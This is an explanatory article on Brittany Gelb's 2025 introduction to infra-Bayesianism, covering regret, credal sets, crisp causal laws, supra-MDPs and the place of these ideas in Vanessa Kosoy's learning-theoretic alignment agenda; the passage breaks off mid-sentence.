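# Brittany Gelb on how infra-Bayesian mathematics serves Vanessa Kosoy's alignment agenda

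## The research programme before 2025 and why few could read it

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to model fully. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the theory and began publishing it in 2020. It is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Kosoy aims to prove, under stated assumptions, how a learning agent will behave.

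Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) introduces the theory in five parts, from its motivation up to decision problems in which another agent predicts what the learner will do. According to the acknowledgements in the opening part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the work was initially commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. It then continued at Kosoy's own group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists two members of CORAL, Kosoy and Appel, and asks for money for a third. A programme that small needs outsiders who can read its mathematics, but for years there were few of them.

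### A bird, three levers and a formula

Kosoy looks for guarantees about a quantity called regret. Gelb's second part, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, explains regret using the example of a bird in front of three levers. When the bird steps on a lever, a hidden mechanism either drops some seeds or does nothing. Lever 1 drops seeds with probability 0.9, lever 2 with probability 0.5 and lever 3 with probability 0.3.

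The bird is the agent. At each time step it takes an action (choosing a lever) and receives an observation (seeds or no seeds). The history is the record of actions and observations so far. The environment is the rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the history and the agent's latest action. The history makes no difference with these levers, but it would if a lever released seeds only when the bird had not just used it. The bird's policy is the rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each action, from the history.

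A loss function puts a number on how bad each observation is, here 0 for seeds and 1 for none. Because the exchange never ends, a plain sum of losses could grow without limit. Gelb therefore shrinks later losses by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

total loss = (1 − γ) × (ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …)

Here ℓ₀ is the loss at the first step, ℓ₁ the loss at the next, and so on. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the total between 0 and 1. A bird with γ near 0 cares about little beyond its next meal. As γ approaches 1, the bird gives more weight to later meals, so it can spend some early steps finding out which lever is best.

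A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history, and so they fix an expected total loss. Write E(π, μ) for the expected total loss of policy π in environment μ. The regret of the policy is then

Reg(π, μ) = E(π, μ) − min E(π′, μ)

where the minimum runs over all possible policies π′. Regret is the price of not having known the environment from the start. A bird that knew the levers would always use lever 1, for an expected loss of 0.1. A bird that always uses lever 3 has an expected loss of 0.7, hence a regret of 0.6.

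One of Gelb's sample policies falls in between. The bird flips a coin between levers 1 and 2 on its first step. After that, it uses the lever with the best record two thirds of the time and picks at random otherwise. The bird will eventually discover that lever 1 is best. But it keeps picking at random on a third of its steps forever, and two out of three random picks land on a worse lever, so its regret settles at one ninth however far-sighted it is. To reduce its regret to zero, the bird has to act on what it has learned by tapering off its experiments at the right pace.

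The bird starts with a hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers possible, and a prior, which gives each of them a probability. Suppose it considers just two: the payout rates above, with probability 0.99, and the same rates in reverse order, with probability 0.01. If it always uses lever 1, its regret is 0 in the likely environment and 0.6 in the unlikely one. The average over the prior, which learning theorists call Bayesian regret, is only 0.006, even though the bird does badly if the rates are reversed.

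A regret bound is a proved upper limit on regret, usually as a function of time and problem size. A bound that must hold in every environment of the class rules out the policy of never trying lever 3. Kosoy calls such a result a frequentist guarantee, and most of the agenda's mathematics is an attempt to prove one for far more capable agents.

### From a regret bound to an aligned AI

Kosoy first set out the agenda in 2018 and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Her plan is to develop a general theory of intelligent agents, then prove guarantees about how well such agents learn, and finally devise a method by which an AI could identify a person's values and act on them.

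Kosoy argues for starting with theory partly because, without it, nobody can be confident that experimental results from today's systems will carry over to new domains, larger scales or different algorithms. In 2018 she added that humanity may get only one attempt. A proof that an AI design is aligned would hold only within a mathematical model, but it would turn a vague worry about the AI into a list of assumptions that people could check one by one. She compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is their own birthday.

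Kosoy concentrates on agents, meaning systems that model the world and make plans, because she expects the catastrophic risks to come from them. She also expects the remedy to be an agent, an aligned AI that protects humanity from unaligned ones. This second premise is much more contentious than the first, and her reasoning partly depends on it. She holds that any poorly understood aspect of agency is a problem for alignment. If an AI lacks that aspect, it is probably too weak to protect anyone. If it has the aspect, it is probably unaligned, since alignment is a small target. Someone who wants only a safe and useful tool need not accept the first half of this dilemma.

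The theory starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives the simpler ones a higher prior probability, and picks the actions with the best expected result. No computer could run it. It is also optimal only on average over its prior, and Kosoy wants to know how an agent will do in the one universe that exists. She sees human history as a hint that better guarantees are possible, because evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, and they turned out to be able to write code and design rockets.

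The rate at which regret shrinks also matters in practice. If an AI is to learn human values, somebody has to show that it will receive enough information to learn them in a reasonable time, and this rate measures that.

AIXI has no such regret bound. Its hypothesis class contains traps, which are states that an agent cannot leave and that keep its regret from shrinking to zero. Ruling out traps does not fully solve the problem, as Kosoy shows with a guessing game. An agent types binary digits into a terminal and earns a reward only after entering the right password of n digits; a wrong entry sends it back to the beginning. The environment is easy to describe, since the only unknown is n bits long, and it has no traps, since the agent can always start again. But there are 2ⁿ possible passwords, about a million for twenty digits, and the agent can find the right one only by trial and error.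 So no agent can have a regret bound that depends only modestly on how complicated the environment is to describe.

Then there is non-realizability, the case in which the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses at all. Infra-Bayesianism enters the agenda here.

In 2018 a critic objected to Kosoy's pursuit of regret bounds, arguing that such guarantees suit bounded problems but cannot apply to steering a civilisation, where nobody can test a theory of nuclear deterrence by starting a war. Kosoy replied that a learner need not try everything. People already know from earlier, safer experience that nuclear war is a bad idea, and the task is to work out which kinds of environment reliably supply such knowledge before the learner meets a trap. This was a fair answer to the charge that learning means blind trial and error, though Kosoy was also conceding that the assumption her answer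 depended on had yet to be found.

Even a perfect regret bound proves only that the agent will competently pursue the goal encoded in its loss function, which may be the wrong goal. Kosoy wrote in 2018 that, given an aligned reward function, a performance guarantee is "to some extent" an alignment guarantee. Her agenda therefore needs a procedure by which the AI learns a person's values without anyone writing them down.

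Her early candidate was delegative reinforcement learning, in which the AI sometimes hands control to a human advisor and learns from the advisor's choices which actions are safe. A commenter asked what happens when the AI is partway through building a nuclear reactor and the advisor does not understand reactors. Kosoy suggested that the AI and the advisor share a diary of their reasoning. The advisor would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, so an AI that learned from the advisor would write the explanation before building anything. She hoped to analyse the idea formally.

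By 2023 the leading candidate was Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy describes as a hypothesised protocol for reliably learning a user's values and acting on them. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to address two further defects of AIXI. First, AIXI values only what it observes, whereas people care about things they will never see, such as how many others suffer from malaria. Second, AIXI judges a hypothesis's simplicity by how easily it describes the agent's own stream of actions and observations. But the equations of physics are simple when they describe particles and fields, and would be far more complicated if they had to describe the colours falling on one person's retina.

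The agenda thus uses infra-Bayesianism for two things, proving learning guarantees when no hypothesis is true and supporting the protocol for learning values. It is harder to replace for the second. Kosoy lists other ways to get guarantees without a true hypothesis. One uses special properties of priors that favour simple hypotheses. Another accepts a bound that gets looser the further the nearest hypothesis is from the truth. In 2023 she did not see how either could reproduce physicalism, or the results about agents that face a predictor. Replacing infra-Bayesianism would therefore also mean giving up her current plan for value learning.

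Much of the agenda, however, lies outside the theory, including the search for priors that a real computer could handle. Kosoy complains that people often confuse the two. In 2023 she was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would do so in time, with most of the work still to do.

Kosoy thinks this work applies to the AI systems that companies train. In a comment on the essay *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she claims that the Bayesian regret of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must vanish in the limit, relative to some natural prior. She includes algorithms that use deep neural networks, but adds that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for them. If she is right, theorems about regret will eventually apply to trained networks, but the connection is a conjecture until somebody finds that prior.

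### Bouncing off

Appel (who writes online as Diffractor) and Kosoy presented the theory in a series of forum posts that begins with their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). The index page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, presents the theory as a new approach to epistemology, decision theory and reinforcement learning. The titles listed there suggest how the difficulty increases, from "Basic Inframeasure Theory" to "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" and then "Inframeasures and Domain Theory".

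In March 2022 Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who found the theory very promising, tried to hire someone to explain it. *Job Offering* (2022) lists topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis as the main subjects an applicant would have to master, with reinforcement learning theory as a bonus. Several people had told Demski that they "bounced off" the existing posts, and Demski was tempted to call this near-universal. Demski had worked carefully through the first three posts and returned to the notes more than once, but still could not apply the concepts with confidence. The job would involve re-explaining the theory from the ground up and helping with a textbook and exercises.

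Chats with several people are weak evidence, but the replies support the same conclusion. A reader with a background in mathematics had also tried and given up, and was no longer sure that the subject was worth the time. Another had read four posts and admitted not knowing "what an inframeasure actually is in words". This reader had looked for a textbook or a recorded talk and found nothing before realising that the posts were original research and its first exposition.

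The mathematics was difficult, and even readers who followed it could miss its purpose. Most writing on the agenda, as Kosoy acknowledged a year later, dealt with the technical side and left people confused about why anyone would want these results. She repeatedly explained the motivation in private conversations.

Readers found interviews easier to follow than the written work. Daniel Filan's 2021 interview with Kosoy, on the podcast AXRP, was the first thing on the subject that one of Demski's commenters had not given up on. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, credited the interview with finally making a summary possible. A second interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), covered the physicalist extension.

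Several people wrote explainers. Adam Shimi wrote a guide to accompany the 2020 posts, for people who planned to read them. Thomas Larsen's May 2022 distillation covered only realizability and decision theory, and Jan Kirchner wrote an elementary explainer.

Someone then offered $500 for an explanation of the theory in game-theoretic terms, and others raised the pool to $1,480. No entry quite met the requirements. David Matolcsi, who also became a critic of the theory, won $1,110 for *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*. The judge thought it the best conceptual explanation to date and the only introduction that offered a really different perspective on the ideas. But it contains no mathematics and does not connect its concepts to the formal definitions. This is a serious omission for an agenda whose whole product is proofs, because a reader could get a good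 feel for the theory without being able to check any of its theorems.

Kosoy also published her own teaching material, a *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* in November 2023 and *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* in October 2024. The lectures were recorded for trainees on a research mentorship programme. They do not cover infra-Bayesian physicalism, and Kosoy apologised for their poor sound. Will Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* covers the agenda's goals for beginners.

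One commenter on Demski's advertisement had said that the missing piece was a short, clean, self-contained article, between the informal introductions and the full sequence, that would convey the main insight even if it had to be less general. Another commenter later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire and to any finished work, and was told "Yes", with no name given.

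## May 2025: why Bayesian guarantees fail when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Gelb's first post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, appeared on 1 May 2025, and readers need little more than elementary probability to follow it. Gelb argues that Bayesian reinforcement learning, the standard theory of a learner that acts, cannot provide the guarantees Kosoy wants for an agent in the real world. The second post, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, appeared on 17 May and covers what the classical theory can guarantee when its assumptions hold.

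### A grain of truth

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over its hypothesis class and shifts probability between hypotheses as observations come in. No-free-lunch theorems rule out a prior that treats every conceivable environment as equally possible, or even one that includes them all. So someone has to choose a smaller class without knowing which environment is the true one.

If the prior gives the true environment any probability above zero, learning theorists say the prior has a grain of truth, and the problem is realizable. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins on the merging of opinions then implies that an agent following a fixed policy will eventually predict its observations about as well as if it had known the true environment from the start. This holds even if the prior gave that environment a probability of only one in a billion.

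The theorem covers only what the agent sees under the policy it follows. A bird that only ever pulls lever 1 can be right about that lever and still be wrong about the other two for the rest of its life.

If the prior gives the true environment probability zero, no evidence can ever raise it, and the agent's predictions may never converge on the truth. Gelb illustrates this with an agent that watches an endless series of coin flips. The agent assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely. Bayes' rule then yields Laplace's rule of succession:

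probability that the next flip is heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

With a real coin, this number converges to the true bias. But suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on.

| Flips so far | Heads | Tails | Forecast for the next flip | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | heads, 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | tails, 3/5 | 4 heads |
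| 7 | 5 | 2 | heads, 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | tails, 11/17 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | heads, 2/3 | 32 tails |

At the end of each run, the agent most strongly favours the side that is about to stop coming up. It needs 3 of the 8 tails to get back to even odds, then 5 of the 16 heads, then 11 of the 32 tails. An agent that always bet on the likelier side would lose about a third of its bets, however long it played. An agent that knew the pattern would lose none, so the first agent's regret never shrinks to zero.

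More data only makes the agent more confident. After about a million flips, at the end of a run of tails, it is 95% certain that the coin's chance of heads lies within a tenth of a percentage point of one third. The next million flips all land heads, and the agent is then at least as certain that the chance lies within the same margin of two thirds.

A false model can do much less damage than this. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the estimate from Laplace's rule converges to 1/2, which Gelb considers a reasonable approximation. That is reasonable for predicting the number of heads in the next thousand flips but terrible for betting on single flips, because after each head the rule gives heads a probability slightly above 1/2, and the next flip is always tails.

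### Worlds that contain the agent

Adding the missing pattern to the prior works for coins, but Gelb argues that no one can do this for the real world, which is far too complex. She also describes a barrier in principle, which she calls irreflexivity. An agent cannot hold a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, because to use a hypothesis it has to work out what the hypothesis predicts. A complete hypothesis about a world that contains the agent would have to cover all of the agent's own computation and everything else, and the agent has only its own computing power to run it on.

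In her interview with Filan, Kosoy had argued that a Bayesian agent is certain the world has low computational complexity, because all of its hypotheses do. She called this a "dogmatic belief" and said it was false.

Gelb lists four settings in which this matters for alignment. The broadest is the real world, which any general theory of agents has to deal with. The second is an AI that is part of its own environment. Classical theory separates the agent from the world, but an AI runs on hardware that people or the AI itself can tamper with. The third is an AI that modifies itself. It needs some model of itself, and irreflexivity means that the model will be imperfect. This bears on whether an aligned AI stays aligned as it changes, builds a more intelligent successor or hands work to sub-agents. The fourth is a group of interacting agents, which will try to model one another. If one agent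 has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of that agent, because Bob's model would then contain a perfect model of himself.

*infra bayesian haggling* explains that two agents of equal complexity face the same difficulty. Neither can represent every environment that the other might create, so in general neither has a grain of truth. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had proposed avoiding this with "reflective oracles", idealised devices that let agents reason about each other without infinite regress. But such an oracle can answer consistently in an enormous number of ways, and the agents must all somehow settle on the same one.

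One of Gelb's readers doubted that irreflexivity is much of an obstacle to learning. The reader imagined a learner that has to identify an unknown function on graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The function gives either the size of the largest clique, a set of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest independent set, in which no two points are joined. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either number for every large graph, so the learner cannot simulate its own hypotheses. But it can tell them apart with a single query, a graph of n points with every pair joined. The answer is n if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole hypothesis class rather than that of its members.

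The reply granted this but called it "mostly immaterial". Outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn seldom contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. People use learning algorithms because there is so much they don't know or can't write down, so the class has to be broad and mostly uninformative. It would be astonishing if such a class, which someone must be able to specify in practice and a machine must be able to learn, also contained an exact description of the universe.

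That is a judgement about plausibility, and nobody in the exchange offered a proof. But the graph example has another weakness as an objection to Gelb. After its one query, the learner knows which function is true but still can't predict what it will return for a large, tangled graph. An agent that had to act on such predictions would not know what to do.

### Bob, Ingrid and Omega

The argument so far shows that an agent in the real world will not have the truth among its hypotheses, and that this is sometimes disastrous. Gelb's main example, a betting game she calls Dutch-booking Bayesians, shows how another agent can exploit this to make the first agent lose steadily.

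Omega, a powerful predictor, has two yes-no questions, A and B. Each answer is yes with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Omega asks Bob, a Bayesian, one of the questions, and Bob can bet on yes, bet on no or decline to bet. If he bets, he gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and what Bob will say.

To Bob the bet looks slightly favourable, since half of 1.10 minus half of 1 is 5 cents. Suppose he would say yes to either question. He is right about both only if both true answers are yes, which has probability 1/4. In the other three cases out of four, Omega can pick a question that he will get wrong. His expected payoff per round is therefore

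0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

or a loss of 47.5 cents. The result is the same for any other pair of answers he might plan to give.

Losing a few rounds may not help Bob. He might conclude that the answers to Omega's questions are usually no, and start betting on no. Omega would foresee this and choose questions whose answer is yes. As long as Bob believes that his answer has no effect on the facts, one side of the bet will always seem to have at least an even chance of winning, which makes the bet worth taking at these odds.

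A Dutch book is a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. The term is slightly loose here because Bob still wins one round in four, but over a hundred rounds he can expect to lose $47.50 and has almost no chance of coming out ahead.

Gelb points out that Bob could give up the assumption that his answer does not affect the facts, and believe that whatever he says will probably be wrong. She regards this as an odd picture of cause and effect. But it is an accurate forecast, and simple enough to state as "I lose three times in four, whatever I say." A Bayesian whose prior gave this hypothesis a reasonable probability would soon learn to decline. The game therefore shows only that a predictor can exploit a Bayesian who has no adequate hypothesis about the predictor, which does not refute Bayesian reasoning. Irreflexivity adds the worry that Bob may be unable to hold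 an adequate hypothesis about an opponent subtler than Omega.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, uses a set of probability distributions as her hypothesis. The set contains every distribution of the kind Bob might have chosen. She judges each option by the distribution in the set under which it does worst. If she plans to say yes to both questions, the worst case is that Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one. Her expected loss is then 47.5 cents, the same as Bob's. Every other pair of answers has a similar worst case. Declining costs nothing under any distribution in the set, so Ingrid declines.

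She does this without any theory of how Omega picks its questions. Her set only has to contain Omega's actual behaviour. Such a hypothesis can be true while leaving most of the world undescribed, which makes it attractive to an agent that cannot describe the world in full.

If a harmless stranger picked the questions by tossing a coin, Ingrid would still decline with the same set in mind, and would miss out on the 5 cents a round that Bob collected. The example also depends on Omega predicting exactly what its opponent will say. If Ingrid answered by tossing a coin whose result Omega could not predict, she would be right half the time on any question and gain 5 cents a round even in the worst case. Declining is her best choice only if she cannot randomise or if Omega can predict the result.

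### Heaven, hell and what a learner can be promised

The second post returns to the case in which the truth is among the hypotheses. Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best possible one, so Gelb first proves that a best policy exists whenever the sets of actions and observations are finite. Discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant, so two policies that behave alike for long enough have almost the same expected loss. Expected loss is therefore continuous, and because the set of policies is compact, some policy attains the minimum expected loss.

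She also proves that the best policy never needs to randomise, because an environment in the classical theory responds only to what the agent has done. Randomising can help against Omega, which also responds to what the agent plans to do.

An agent can do badly even when one of its hypotheses is true. Gelb borrows an example from Marcus Hutter, an environment called HeavenHell, in which the agent goes left or right and can never undo its first move. Left leads to heaven, where the loss is 0 at every step, and right leads to hell, where it is 1 at every step. In a second environment, left leads to hell and right leads to heaven.

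If an agent does not know whether it is in HeavenHell or the swapped version, and it goes right with probability p, its regret is p in HeavenHell and 1 − p in the swapped version. These regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, and because Hell is a trap, making the agent more far-sighted does not reduce it.

Gelb gives the agent a prior of 0.4 on HeavenHell and 0.6 on the swapped version. Its best choice on average is to go right, which carries a 40% chance of eternal hell. The agent's prior has a grain of truth, and after one observation it knows with certainty which environment it is in. Its predictions are then perfect, but it is too late to use the knowledge.

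Gelb therefore needs a stronger notion than accurate prediction. She calls a class of environments learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. HeavenHell and its mirror image are each learnable alone, but the class containing both is not. A class of lever environments like the bird's is learnable, because a few wasted steps add almost nothing to a far-sighted bird's regret.

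*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the same rule of thumb, that a class will be learnable if no mistake made over a short period does too much harm in any of its environments. The real world fails this test, since people and machines can die. According to the post, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do where there may be traps.

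For classes that are learnable, Gelb proves a reassuring result. Call a prior non-dogmatic if it gives every environment in the class a probability above zero. If a countable class is learnable at all, then the Bayes-optimal policies for any non-dogmatic prior will learn it. (A countable class is one whose members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.)

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the Bayes-optimal policies fail in some environment with prior probability w, so that for values of γ arbitrarily close to 1 their regret there is at least some fixed amount ε. Their average regret over the prior is then at least w × ε for those values. Since the class is learnable, some other family of policies drives regret to zero in every environment, and therefore on average. For γ close enough to 1, this other family has lower average regret than the Bayes-optimal one, which contradicts the definition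 of a Bayes-optimal policy as one with the lowest average regret.

This partly closes the gap between Bayesian regret and the guarantees Kosoy prefers. A short-sighted bird could neglect an environment it gave a probability of 1%, but a sufficiently far-sighted bird with a Bayes-optimal policy would not, because the regret from neglecting that environment would eventually dominate its average regret.

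The guarantee also requires that the class be free of inescapable dilemmas like the one in HeavenHell, and that the agent find the exact Bayes-optimal policy, which may be far beyond any real computer. The class must be countable, which excludes even the set of all possible biases of a coin, a case that needs a separate argument. The proposition gives no rate of convergence. The same reasoning shows that regret in an environment is at most the average regret divided by that environment's prior probability, so if that probability is one in a million, the bound is a million times the average regret. The guarantee covers only environments in the class, so it doesn't apply to an environment with prior probability zero, and irreflexivity puts an agent in the real world in such an environment.

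Readers of the second post also questioned how it represents what an agent wants. One noticed that the formula for total loss used only the latest observation, although an earlier definition let the loss depend on the whole history. The reply confirmed that the formula covered a special case. Even in the general version, the loss depends only on the agent's own actions and observations. A commenter said this probably leaves out most humans, who "don't stop caring about their children when blindfolded".

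Kosoy sees the same defect in AIXI, but widening the loss function creates another difficulty. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers agents whose rewards may not show up in anything they observe. Such problems are in general unlearnable, even when every action is reversible, because two hypotheses can predict the same observations but disagree about which action is good. The agent then cannot learn from any amount of experience which hypothesis to believe.

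## From August 2025: sets of probabilities, worst-case choice and regret bounds

The classical guarantees in the second part of Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* do not cover an agent whose hypotheses are all false. In the third part, which appeared on 22 August 2025, Gelb redefines a hypothesis as a set of environments, and the agent needs only for the true environment to be in the set. The fourth part, "Crisp Supra-Decision Processes", applies this to worlds that move between states and addresses how fast an agent can learn them.

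### From an urn to a law

Gelb uses an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn containing 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A Bayesian would assign a probability to each possible proportion, but Gelb's observer assigns none. This is called Knightian uncertainty, and it differs from assigning a probability and having little confidence in it. The observer's belief is the set of all probability distributions over red and black. If the observer learns that at most 25 balls are red, they keep only the distributions that give red a probability between 0 and 1/4.

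Both beliefs are credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. A closed set includes its limits, so 1/4 itself belongs. A convex set includes every mixture of its members. Someone who thinks the chance of red might be 0 or might be 1/4 has no grounds for excluding 1/8, the chance of red when a fair coin decides which of two such urns to draw from.

The worst-case expected loss over a credal set is the largest expected loss under any distribution in it. If the observer loses 1 when a red ball comes up, the worst case is 0.25. If the observer loses 1 on black instead, the worst case is 1, since there may be no red balls. These two numbers add to 1.25, so no single distribution could produce both. Requiring the credal set to be convex doesn't change the worst case, because the expected loss of a mixture always lies between those of the distributions being mixed.

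For an agent that acts, the distribution also depends on its policy. Gelb's hypothesis is therefore a crisp causal law Λ, a map from policies to credal sets, defined using a set of environments. A policy π and an environment μ together determine a distribution over infinite histories, and Λ(π) is the smallest credal set that contains these distributions for every μ in the set. In Gelb's example, the agent's first action leads to a particular observation with probability 1/12 in one environment and probability 1 in another, so the law allows every probability from 1/12 to 1.

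The rest follows the classical definitions, with a maximum added:

W(π, Λ) = the largest expected loss over the distributions in Λ(π)

V(Λ) = the smallest W(π, Λ) that any policy can reach

Reg(π, Λ) = W(π, Λ) − V(Λ)

The minimax rule is to choose a policy that reaches V(Λ). Gelb proves that such a policy exists because W varies continuously with the policy and the set of policies is compact.

Gelb's policies are deterministic. An agent that wants to randomize tosses a coin as an action and then observes how it lands. The environment determines the result, so a law can allow for coins that are biased or that somebody else can predict. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian in the betting game, could profit from tossing a coin only if her law excluded an Omega that foresees the toss.

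### A guarantee without a true model

Suppose the true environment μ* is compatible with the law Λ: whatever policy π the agent follows, the true distribution over histories belongs to Λ(π). Then

E(π, μ*) ≤ W(π, Λ) = V(Λ) + Reg(π, Λ)

The first step holds because W is a maximum over a set that includes the true distribution. The second rearranges the definition of regret. So the agent's actual expected loss is at most the law's best worst-case loss plus the agent's regret. This requires some usable law to be true, but the agent doesn't need to hold μ* as a hypothesis or be able to compute it, so irreflexivity is not an obstacle.

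An agent bets on an endless series of coin flips and loses 1 for each wrong bet. Every odd-numbered flip lands heads, while the even-numbered flips follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent. The law Λ contains every environment in which the odd flips land heads. At worst the agent gets all the even flips wrong, so V(Λ) is about 1/2 for a far-sighted agent, and betting heads on the odd flips is enough to guarantee that value. If the even flips behave like fair coin flips, the agent loses only about a quarter of its bets.

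Usually the agent does not know which law holds. Gelb defines learnability as before, with laws in place of environments and Reg(π, Λ) in place of classical regret, and her theorem about non-dogmatic priors carries over. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several laws can be true at once. The inequality holds for each of them, so an agent with low regret under every law benefits from the most favourable true one.

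Regret is always measured against V(Λ), which may be much worse than the best loss possible in μ*. So an agent can have zero regret under a true law and still do far worse than someone who knew the pattern in the even flips.

### Averages outside, worst case inside

Gelb averages regret over a prior on laws and calls the result infra-regret. Two readers found it strange that the agent assumes the worst within each law but uses probabilities when it is unsure which law holds.

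Kosoy replied that the prior is optional, and that her papers bound the regret under every law in the class without averaging. One could also replace the prior with a credal set of priors, which includes both the average and the worst case as special cases. With an ordinary prior, infra-regret measures how much the agent loses on average by not knowing the law from the start.

A reader then asked how to justify assigning probabilities to laws when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. Kosoy suggested starting from a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Nobody could compute with that prior, so each hypothesis would be replaced with a manageable law that describes it more coarsely. She also reads the prior as a way to demand less of the agent under complicated laws, because these take longer to learn. This reading is easier to defend because it does not depend on the probabilities being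 correct. Regret under a law is at most the infra-regret divided by that law's prior probability, so the prior only determines how tight each guarantee is.

Vinayak Pathak, who had raised the example of cliques in graphs, proposed a different definition, which keeps classical regret for each environment, averages it over a prior, and takes the worst case over a credal set of priors. He soon conceded that this does not address non-realizability. With the coin flips, for example, any policy faces some environment in the law that makes every even-numbered bet wrong, while a policy made for that environment would get them all right. Classical regret in that environment therefore stays near 1/2 however long the agent learns. Regret under the law instead compares the agent's performance with what it could have guaranteed by knowing the law, which a learner can hope to match.

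### Tigers and coarse maps

The fourth part starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A supra-MDP replaces the single next-state distribution with a credal set of distributions. The environment may pick a different member of the set each time, based on the entire history so far.

Gelb's example is a group that protects Sumatran tigers. Each year, it either runs an anti-poaching programme or spends the money elsewhere. With the programme, the population dies out with probability 0.06. Without it, the probability depends on how well the tigers' subpopulations are connected, which is hard to measure and changes with factors such as prey. The best estimates are 0.20 for poor connections and 0.08 for better ones, so Gelb uses the whole range from 0.08 to 0.20.

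For illustration, suppose that extinction counts as a loss of 1, the programme counts as a loss of c, and the group looks one year ahead. Managing the tigers has an expected loss of c + 0.06. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.20 in the worst case and 0.08 in the best. A group that follows the minimax rule manages the tigers whenever c is below 0.14, while one that assumes the best case does so only when c is below 0.02. At c = 0.10, the minimax group manages the tigers and has an expected loss of 0.16. If the true probability of extinction without management was 0.08, that is twice the expected loss of doing nothing.

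For longer horizons the group can work backwards from the last year. Write L(s, a) for the loss in state s under action a, and C(s, n) for the best worst-case loss from year n onwards:

C(s, n) = min over a of [ L(s, a) + max over the credal set of the expected C(s′, n + 1) ]

Gelb's printed formula leaves out L(s, a), apparently by mistake. Without that term, only the last year's loss counts, so the group would choose to manage in the first year however large the loss from managing. Restoring the term gives the threshold of 0.14 again. Adding one more year raises the threshold to about 0.25, because a population that dies out early adds a loss of 1 in each remaining year. The calculation is fast when each credal set has finitely many corners, since the worst case always occurs at a corner.

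Supra-MDPs also let an agent ignore detail safely. Suppose a full model of the tigers has three states: extinct, well connected and poorly connected. If we merge the last two into "extant", the credal set for doing nothing runs from 0.08 to 0.20. Gelb does the same for any MDP. For each action in each merged state, she collects the transition probabilities from all the original states it contains, converts them into probabilities over merged states, and takes the smallest credal set that contains them.

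The full system's real transitions always lie in these sets, so the full system is compatible with the coarse model and the inequality applies. A policy with a worst-case loss of 0.16 in the two-state model has an expected loss of at most 0.16 in the full one, even if the full one has a billion states. For this bound to hold, the loss must depend only on the merged state and the action, or the coarse model must use the highest loss within each merged state.

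Gelb also defines the supra-POMDP, a version in which the agent sees only observations and has to guess the state. Every crisp causal law corresponds to a crisp supra-POMDP and vice versa, but some laws do not come from any supra-MDP.

### How fast an agent can learn

The tiger group knew its credal sets, but a learner that had to discover them would face a trap, since no one can bring the tigers back for another try. The bounds Gelb reports therefore concern episodic problems, in which the world returns to its initial state after every H steps. She treats each problem as a game against a second player, Nature, who chooses from the credal set. The agent sees the resulting state but not Nature's choice.

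Comparing the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight would be hopeless. As Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, recount, Tian and colleagues proved in 2021 that this kind of regret can be as large as the smaller of √(2ᴴE) and E after E episodes, up to a constant. With episodes of 40 steps, average regret need not start shrinking for about a trillion episodes. Tian and colleagues instead compared the learner with the value it could guarantee in the game, as regret under a law does. For S states and A actions, their efficient algorithm has a total regret of order

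H² × (S × A × E²)^(1/3)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Total regret grows as E^(2/3), so cutting the average per episode to a tenth takes a thousand times as many episodes. With growth of √E, a hundred times as many would do. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had proved a square-root bound for a class of lever problems in which linear constraints define the laws. Appel and Kosoy then obtained one for episodic supra-MDPs:

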